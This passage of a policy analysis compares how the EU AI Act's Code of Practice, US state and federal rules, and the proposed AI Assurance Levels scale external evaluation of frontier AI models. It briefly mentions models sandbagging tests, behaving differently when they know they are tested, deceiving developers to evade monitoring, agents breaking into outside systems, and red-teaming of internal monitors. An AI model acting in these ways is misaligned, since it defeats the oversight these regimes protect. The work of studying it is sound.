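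Article 55 imposes the same four duties however dangerous the model is. A provider whose model barely crosses the compute threshold has the same duties as OpenAI would have for a model it rated Critical. The article doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part in the evaluation.

That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the safety and security commitments, which apply only to models with systemic risk. Following these commitments does not conclusively prove compliance with the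 Act.

### Lighter and fuller assessment

The Code's closest equivalent to a general rule on depth is its recital on proportionality, in which signatories recognise that the degree of scrutiny, particularly the detail in their documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risks at each point in a model's life. IEEE 1012 has a similar rule but also lists minimum tasks for each integrity level, which the Code does not.

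It does distinguish two amounts of work.

| | Lighter-touch evaluation | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies | Before release, when the reasons for accepting the risk weaken, and normally every six months for the provider's most capable models |
| Methods | Can be automated, with no set standard of rigour | State-of-the-art evaluations, open-ended testing, risk modelling and estimates of harm |
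| Outside evaluators | Not required | Required, with two exemptions |

If a lighter check, an incident, or post-release monitoring reveals a problem, the provider must widen or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one. It does not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

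For each risk, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may express the estimate as a matrix, much like IEEE's alternative matrix, which might rate a risk as unlikely but high in impact. IEEE's matrix helps determine which checks are done. Under the Code, most of the checking comes before the estimate, which helps the provider decide whether to go ahead.

Suppose a developer is training a model that will take 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, it must adopt a safety framework describing how it will manage the risks, and the framework must be in place at least two weeks before release. The full assessment follows, and the AI Office normally receives the resulting Model Report by the release date. The report includes at least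 five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check some of the developer's interpretation of the results.

### Tiers that the provider defines

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires providers to define measurable tiers, based on what the model can do, for each of the four compulsory risks. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so that the provider commits to a boundary before there is commercial pressure to cross it. For other risks, a provider can use different criteria if tiers don't suit those risks.

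Providers then use the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Their frameworks must describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier their models have reached.

These requirements improve on a company policy that executives can drop at will, but they leave providers a lot of discretion. A provider can meet the numerical minimum by defining, for each risk, one tier that its model has not reached. Its description of future safeguards could also lack detail. OpenAI's 2025 framework included a Critical tier, for instance, but OpenAI put off specifying the safeguards for it.

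Tiers can include a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, but don't have to. A provider could therefore leave deception out of its tiers, but it would still have to consider deception when assessing the risk of losing control.

The Code leaves the tier classification to the provider and, unlike IEEE 1012, doesn't require the evaluators to confirm it. The AI Office, however, receives the unredacted framework and Model Report and can challenge either.

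### What outside evaluators must get before release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators, in addition to the provider's own teams, to test the model as part of the full assessment. An independent evaluator must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. The provider chooses the evaluators and explains the choice in its Model Report.

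The Code lists what they should receive, and much of the list would satisfy an IEEE checker asking for the inputs to a task:

- Access to the model can include its written reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and a version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information includes the model's instructions, relevant training data and the results of earlier evaluations.
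- Time must be enough to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Resources include computing power, staff and engineering help, partly so that evaluators can fix software bugs that would make the model look less capable than it is.

Four weeks is more than many assessors had in 2025, but far less than certification takes in aviation. Terms such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" make most of the list less firm. For example, an evaluator that wanted to examine a model's activations would have to persuade the provider that the risk called for it.

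Providers can do without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they cannot find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in its Model Report.

The exemption for a failed search for assessors is understandable while they are scarce, but it makes the depth of assessment depend on the labour market. Skilled evaluators are likely to be hardest to find for the newest and strangest capabilities, where outside testing would be most useful. Under IEEE 1012, a project that can't find enough checkers must still complete the same minimum tasks.

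### Access after release

Testing before release is limited to evaluators the provider has appointed and to the time available. Measure 3.5 therefore requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to three things:

- the most capable version on the market, judged separately for each systemic risk
- that version's chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer, if these are available
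- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning

An evaluator who has only the public version of a model may learn that it refuses to help with a biological weapon. With a version that has fewer safeguards, the evaluator can also find out how much help the model could give if somebody got around the refusal. Reasoning traces can show whether the model's reasoning refers to being tested, which would cast doubt on its good behaviour.

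Providers must publish the criteria they use to select these evaluators, and they can set stricter criteria for the version with fewer safeguards. Providers may offer access through an online interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They must not train models on the evaluators' tests without express permission.

Measure 3.5 also protects evaluators who publish unwelcome findings. A provider may not retaliate by taking legal action against them or cutting off their access if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing confidential data. The provider normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk. The exemption for similarly safe or safer models also applies here, but the exemption for a failed search doesn't.

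### Whether scrutiny deepens as the tier rises

A provider's own tier directly affects its safeguards. Its effect on assessment is mostly indirect.

| Duty under the Code | What makes it more demanding |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | A higher tier, according to the provider's framework |
| Tests of safeguards | Greater reliance on safeguards when deciding that the risk is acceptable |
| Documents and reports | Greater systemic risk; smaller companies may give less detail |
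| Six-monthly updates | Being among the provider's most capable models on the market |
| External evaluation before release | No link to the tier |
| External access after release | No link to the tier |

Safeguard testing comes closest to a task that deepens with the risk tier. A filter needs little testing if the model is not capable enough to help someone make a weapon, because the provider can accept the risk without relying on the filter. If a more capable model is acceptable only because the filter works, the Code requires broader and deeper tests, including deliberate attempts to get around it. External evaluators work under the same appendix, so their work should deepen too, but no one has specified how much more testing a higher tier requires.

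The rule that testers must match the skill of likely attackers has a similar effect. A provider worried about a well-funded criminal group must work harder to draw out the model's abilities than one worried about a lone amateur. The effort required depends on the scenario the provider has chosen to analyse, and only loosely on the tier.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much more specific. A provider has two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The drafters could have set a similar fixed scale for external evaluation, for example by requiring more time and fuller access at a provider's highest tier, but that would have required tiers defined the same way at every company.

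### The objection to the access terms

A developer can object that the Code calls for more access than the industry normally gives. Brundage and colleagues found that most assessors in 2025 had only black-box access. Free access to a version with few safeguards also creates risks, since a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak dangerous answers. Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators, so a company could reasonably argue that the Code goes beyond the law it is meant to explain.

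The legal part of the objection is the weakest, because signing the Code is voluntary and a company that dislikes its terms can try to demonstrate compliance another way. The Code also addresses some of the security concern by requiring protection for sensitive access and allowing evaluators to work on the provider's premises.

The Code is meant to set a standard higher than common practice, and it defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice. Some companies had already given a few assessors more than black-box access, and Anthropic has since gone much further with METR. Customer-level access would make many of the required evaluations impossible, because testers could not separate what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. The cost to small developers is a fair concern, and the Code lets them ask the AI Office for help.

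### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's list in August 2026 had 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Companies outside the Code still have the four legal duties if their models are in the category, but they have not promised outside evaluators the access in Measure 3.5.

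The compute threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If it stays fixed as the frontier advances, it may cover more models that are well behind the most capable ones. The providers of those models would then have to go through the full process or argue against the designation.

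The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

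The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents and had asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

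The Commission's power to evaluate a model could provide a deeper external assessment than the Code does, since it doesn't depend on the provider choosing the evaluator. But the Commission has few people to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 in October. Outside experts can help, and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a scientific panel with 60 members and a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Even so, METR sent six evaluators to Anthropic alone, and the AI Office could not work at that depth with every provider at once.

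The Commission's authority before a model's release is also uncertain. According to Uuk's October newsletter, the Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has signed the Code, which covers risks during development, but it is unclear how far the Commission could enforce that commitment where the Act itself doesn't apply. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

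Three civil society groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have called in an open letter for the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' compute use and evaluation results. They argue, as Uuk summarises it in November, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Without checks, a model could stay out of the systemic-risk category because its compute was under-reported, or stay in a lower tier because its provider read the test results generously.

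The public also can't easily judge how much external evaluation the Code has produced. Providers send available reports from external evaluators to the AI Office with their Model Reports, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. Published work such as METR's reviews of Anthropic shows that external assessment is taking place, but not whether the Code prompted it. The AI Office can judge this better, because a provider that uses no external evaluator has to explain why. Without revealing anything confidential about a particular model, it could publish how many models had external evaluations, how long the evaluators had, and how often providers gave a failed search for evaluators as their reason for not using one.

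## Tiers in US state and federal law

The EU's Code of Practice brings outside evaluators into the full assessment of a model at companies that sign it. US state laws mostly require developers to describe what outside evaluators did. Illinois is an exception and will require an annual audit starting in 2028. The federal government also examines some new models before release, under rules it has not published.

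### California's two tiers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its lower tier covers every frontier developer, meaning any company above the 10^26 compute threshold. Its upper tier covers large frontier developers, which also exceed the $500 million revenue threshold.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives the main duties for each tier. Every frontier developer must:

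- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and review it every year
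- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report, with their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months

A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold resembles the top grade of consequence in IEEE 1012, but California doesn't use it to assign tiers. A large developer whose best model took a lot of computing power to train has the same duties whether or not that model could help someone build a weapon.

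The statutory threshold is also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A cyberattack that destroyed $10 billion of property would count as catastrophic under California law but fall well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition. A company therefore can't assume that thresholds written for its own purposes include every harm the law covers.

SB 53 mentions outside assessors in two disclosure provisions, neither of which requires an assessment. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards, and the transparency report must summarise how far they were involved. A developer could comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

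The law still requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. If the developer promises in its framework to get an outside review of every new model, skipping one breaks the law. The developer can remove the promise later, but must publish the change and justify it.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a State Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

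### New York drops its audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began with an audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the version signed in December 2025 required large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their safety and security protocols. Developers also had to publish a redacted report and send it to the state.

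New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act with legislators and signed them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the audit requirement and added a transparency report modelled on California's. Large developers will have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but won't have to use any.

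New York's duties in each tier are nearly the same as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, so some officials will be responsible for reading what developers submit.

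Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models fall outside both tiers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The law therefore applies to the company that trained the model, even if another company puts it to a dangerous use, whereas an integrity level depends on that use.

The argument for requiring disclosure first is that nobody yet knows which checks to prescribe. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a good reason not to write a fixed list of tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to drop New York's audit requirement, since the auditors would have checked each developer against that developer's own protocols.

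### The Illinois audit

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require third-party audits of frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's two tiers and similar disclosure duties. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must also hire an auditor every year. The Act specifies several parts of the job:

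- **Competence.** The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.
- **Independence.** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results.
- **Access.** The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
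- **Findings.** The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed.

This audit is the nearest thing in US law to a mandatory task in IEEE 1012, with a defined subject, a right to the necessary inputs and a required report. But the auditor only has to check compliance with the section on frameworks and disclosure, not test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough. A developer could therefore fail for missing an ambitious target that a rival with a weaker framework never set, and the rival could pass easily.

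An auditor might go deeper because the audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company states that its model can't significantly help someone build a biological weapon, an auditor could reasonably ask to see the evidence. The Act doesn't specify how far the auditor should go, and a cautious auditor might only confirm that the company ran the tests it described.

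All audited companies get the same kind of audit, and a revenue threshold determines which companies are audited. Three imaginary developers illustrate how the tiers work. Alder has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year, so it needs an audit. Birch has trained an equally large and capable model but earns $100 million a year, so it has only the lower tier's duties. Cedar earns $10 billion a year but has never used more than 8 × 10^25 operations on a model, so it falls outside both tiers, even if better methods have made its model as dangerous as Alder's.

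The audit is also annual rather than tied to a release. If Alder's audit ends in March and Alder releases a far more capable model in April, nearly a year could pass before the next audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. But the Act doesn't require another audit after an incident, whereas under the EU's Code a provider may have to deepen its assessment.

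The public and the state will both see redacted reports. DLA Piper notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep one while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The maximum penalty for failing to arrange an audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%.

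A separate Illinois bill, *HB4705*, combines audits of large frontier developers with child-protection duties for chatbot companies. DLA Piper reports that a new Virginia law, SB 384, requires officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers.

### Federal review without published tiers

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Just Security argues that the order couldn't lawfully have created one, because it invoked no statute that would allow it.

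Ten days later, the Commerce Department used another means, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Export controls restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5.

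OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default.

Lawfare concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) had reached the same view in June, as had the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). A company may formally be free to refuse a review, but after June 12 it had to consider that the government might take its model off the market.

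The arrangement gives companies less information than a licensing system usually would about who is covered and what evidence to submit. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Developers' staff may know more than the public, but an outside assessor can't tell which models the framework covers, what the government tests or what result would delay a release.

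Deciding case by case lets officials respond to what a model can do, whatever its training compute. Engineers use similar judgment when they assign an integrity level, but they work from published grades of consequence and have to record their reasons, so someone else can challenge the result. Without published criteria, officials could review two similar models very differently, and nobody outside could show that they had.

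The order also allows little time. Thirty days is about the same as the 20 business days that the EU's Code describes as appropriate for most external evaluations, but under the order it is the maximum.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX pledged to the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company's commitments depend only on whether it signed, so Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promise as OpenAI.

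### Three proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would replace these informal arrangements with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who evaluates models and what requirements a model must meet.

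Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, in which duties such as independent audits and incident reports varied with the developer's size. An earlier draft from the same legislators would have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These developers would not have had to produce even a transparency report, however capable their models were.

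Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This gives the outside check more force because an unfavourable finding could stop a release, much as an aviation authority can refuse to certify an aircraft.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Testing before internal deployment matters because an unreleased model can do damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

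The draft would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim considers the draft the strongest of the three but criticises its timing, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audit requirement.

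How well each of these proposals would match scrutiny to risk depends on its rule for deciding which models it covers. Hashim and colleagues give no numerical criterion for coverage under any of the proposals and describe no grades among the covered models. Government standards under the SAFE draft could eventually set deeper tests for more dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have a harder job because they would have no binding standards for what a model must pass.

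None of the three would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state rules on third-party auditing, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. To avoid duplication, Illinois officials can let developers comply through a federal law that includes substantially equivalent independent audits. A verification organisation might well qualify as the third party that Illinois requires, but it is less clear that government evaluators would.

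### Amodei's outline and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed further rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to assess the stronger model first.

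David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The term means that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The cost to those rivals depends on what each tier requires, as it does with the 10^25 threshold that Sacks also complained about. Amodei's outline would be easier to defend against this charge if only the most dangerous models needed embedded evaluators.

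### The US schemes compared

| Scheme | Assignment rule | Number of tiers | External tasks made mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26; revenue above $500 million for the upper tier | 2 | None; large developers disclose how far outsiders took part |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Training compute above 10^26; a revenue line for the upper tier | 2 | None; the same disclosure |
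| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same as California's | 2 | Annual compliance audit for large developers from 2028 |
| June 2026 executive order | "Covered frontier model", with unpublished criteria | None published | None formally; voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| White House accord | Signing it | 1 | None; signatories have promised to hire an auditor |
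| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer size, in the July version | Varies with size, in the July version | Checks by independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models | None described | Checks by independent verification organisations, with government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Advanced models | None described | Government tests before internal or external deployment |
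| Amodei's outline | Frontier companies | None described | Outside testing and embedded evaluators |

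## A scale of depth for external assessment

The six companies in the White House accord promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. The commitments Stan lists also include an internal safety team, a roadmap for technical controls and a planned meeting of an independent board committee, but they don't specify how deep the audit must go. A company could keep its promise by having a small firm test one model for three weeks or by giving a large team access for several years.

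Brundage and colleagues designed the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such audits apart. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company's safety and security. Even at a high level, that conclusion may be that the company's safeguards are poor. AAL-1 and AAL-2 mainly catch mistakes, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also meant to catch deliberate deception.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

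An AAL-1 audit examines one AI system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors send inputs to several versions of the model and study the outputs, including its written reasoning. They can switch the model's safety filters on and off. They also run private tests for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack and manipulation, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and interview key staff about how the company is run. The company describes in writing how it trained the model, and the auditors largely take this description on trust.

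Brundage and colleagues give the example of an AAL-1 audit that lasts three weeks and finds no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. AAL-1 can detect dangers that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't detect capabilities that emerge only with sophisticated elicitation, the effort to draw out what a model can do. It also misses undisclosed models and staff who ignore written procedures. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this work wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other industries.

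An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and also covers the company's wider practices. The auditors can see some of a model's internal workings and remove all its safeguards. They get samples of training and testing logs, some of the training data, and records of past incidents, computing use and release decisions. They rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For example, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, check that customers are using the same model the auditors examined, and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also interview staff in several departments to compare what people do with what the policies require.

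An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's capability evaluations and that staff completed the required checks before a particular release. The audit can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but it can miss problems in anything the auditors didn't sample, and it would probably miss a training run that the company hid.

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, brings in specialists and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditors have full access to every model, including its weights. They review major decisions as the company makes them, read internal messages about safety, and use software to detect changes in models and deployments. They also look for undisclosed models through compute accounting, which tracks how the company's chips are used.

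The example conclusion for AAL-3 is that compute accounting confirms there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. An assessment at this level should reveal most concealment and corner-cutting, but it could still miss sophisticated deception that compromised the monitoring equipment, or tampering with chips before they reached the company.

AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently selected teams monitor it continuously and make unannounced inspections. The chips produce records of their activity that are hard to forge, testers take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. An auditor could conclude that the company stayed within agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. AAL-4 should detect fairly small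 hidden training runs, but not a completely new evasion technique. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this degree of confidence from arms control, and suggest that AAL-4 might one day help verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

The lists of what each AAL can detect are based on judgment, as was the matching of methods to safety integrity levels. Someone could test the lists by planting known flaws in a company's records or safeguards and counting how many the auditors find at each level.

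### Costs and readiness

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". They also assume in their readiness dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable | Assessors have done work of roughly this depth |
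| AAL-2 | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Some assessors have the access, but common methods are lacking |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Anthropic has committed to continuing access, but not on AAL-3 terms |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | No known pilot |

No published audit appears to have stated an AAL yet, so the forecasts can be compared only with assessments that resemble parts of the scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early ones. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging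 Face.

Neither assessment fits a single level. The Anthropic pilot was as short as an AAL-1 audit, but it examined internal systems that an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see. At OpenAI, the evaluators saw inside the company but could not query the model involved, and querying is the most basic access at AAL-1. If auditors start stating levels, they will need a rule for such mixed cases. The safest rule would be to use the lowest level that any major part of the work reached, so that generous access would not raise the level of a six-day visit.

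The forecast for AAL-2 was about right on access but too optimistic about methods. METR used extensive non-public data in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, though the assessment covered a single month. The field still lacks the standard methods that AAL-2 was expected to require.

AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly. But AAL-3 also requires access to every model and reliable compute accounting. In January, tools that let auditors test a model without either side revealing its secrets had worked only on small systems outside normal use.

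### Confidence in the audit and importance of the model

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least an AAL-1 audit across frontier AI, with the leading developers moving up to AAL-2 soon. They suggest that the leading group might include any company that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best. They note that a law could require different AALs at different thresholds, but they don't propose a particular scheme.

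An AAL grades confidence in the audit, while an integrity level grades the importance of what is being checked. A harmless translation model could get an AAL-3 audit and a model that helps people build weapons could get an AAL-1 audit, and both labels would be accurate. IEEE 1012 avoids this mismatch by setting minimum tasks for each integrity level, but no such rule links the AI risk tiers to the AALs.

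The paper gives two reasons for choosing a deeper audit. One is that a mistaken conclusion would do more harm, and the other is that the company has strong incentives to cut corners. Being close to the frontier is only a rough guide to the harm or the incentives.

Someone also has to write and update the rule. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer whose standards would need government approval, like the board that supervises the auditors of US public companies. A government body could also do it, perhaps the ten-person AI safety board that President Trump plans, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

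### The experience of the Common Criteria

Computer security has had a scale of audit depth since the 1990s. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards, has seven evaluation assurance levels. At level 1, evaluators test whether the product works as documented. From level 2 they also study its design and repeat a sample of the developer's tests, and from level 4 they examine source code. Levels 5 and 6 require increasingly formal descriptions of the design, and level 7 also requires mathematical proof.

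Buyers choose the depth of assessment by requiring a level in their contracts, or vendors pay for a level they hope will satisfy buyers. The standard doesn't specify which products need which level.

Windows 2000 shows the weakness of this arrangement. It earned level 4 in 2002, and Microsoft went on fixing serious security flaws in it for years. Those flaws didn't make the certificate false, because the evaluators had used requirements that assumed a well-managed group of users with no hostile intent. The requirements covered accidental or casual attempts to get around the security, but not determined attackers on the internet. A buyer who looked only at the level would not have known about this limit.

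Governments later relied less on the levels. The US scheme moved to requirements written for particular kinds of product, with specific tests for each. Countries that accept one another's certificates had generally done so up to level 4. In 2014, they lowered that limit to level 2, except for evaluations that follow jointly written requirements.

An AAL could mislead buyers in the same way. An AAL-2 rating would be little evidence about biological weapons risk if the auditors had spent their time on cybersecurity. An audit report therefore needs to state which risks and claims it covered, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. A regulator would do better to specify tasks for each risk than to require only a level.

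### Joining risk tiers to tasks

A simple rule could sort models into three tiers by the harm they could do without their safeguards. A low-tier model could not significantly help cause catastrophic harm. A middle-tier model could make an existing way to cause such harm much easier. A model would be high-tier if it could provide a new way to cause such harm, or if people rely on it in settings where sabotage could be catastrophic.

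IEEE 1012 lets engineers take safeguards into account when they set a software integrity level. Doing the same for frontier AI assessment would be circular, because a developer could get a lighter audit by claiming that its filters work, and the lighter audit might not be deep enough to check the claim.

The table below is an original illustration. No law, standard or company uses it, and its numbers are starting points for argument.

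| Minimum external task | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private capability tests | Standard tests with the safety filters off | Add skilled elicitation and checks for sandbagging | Repeat during training and after major changes |
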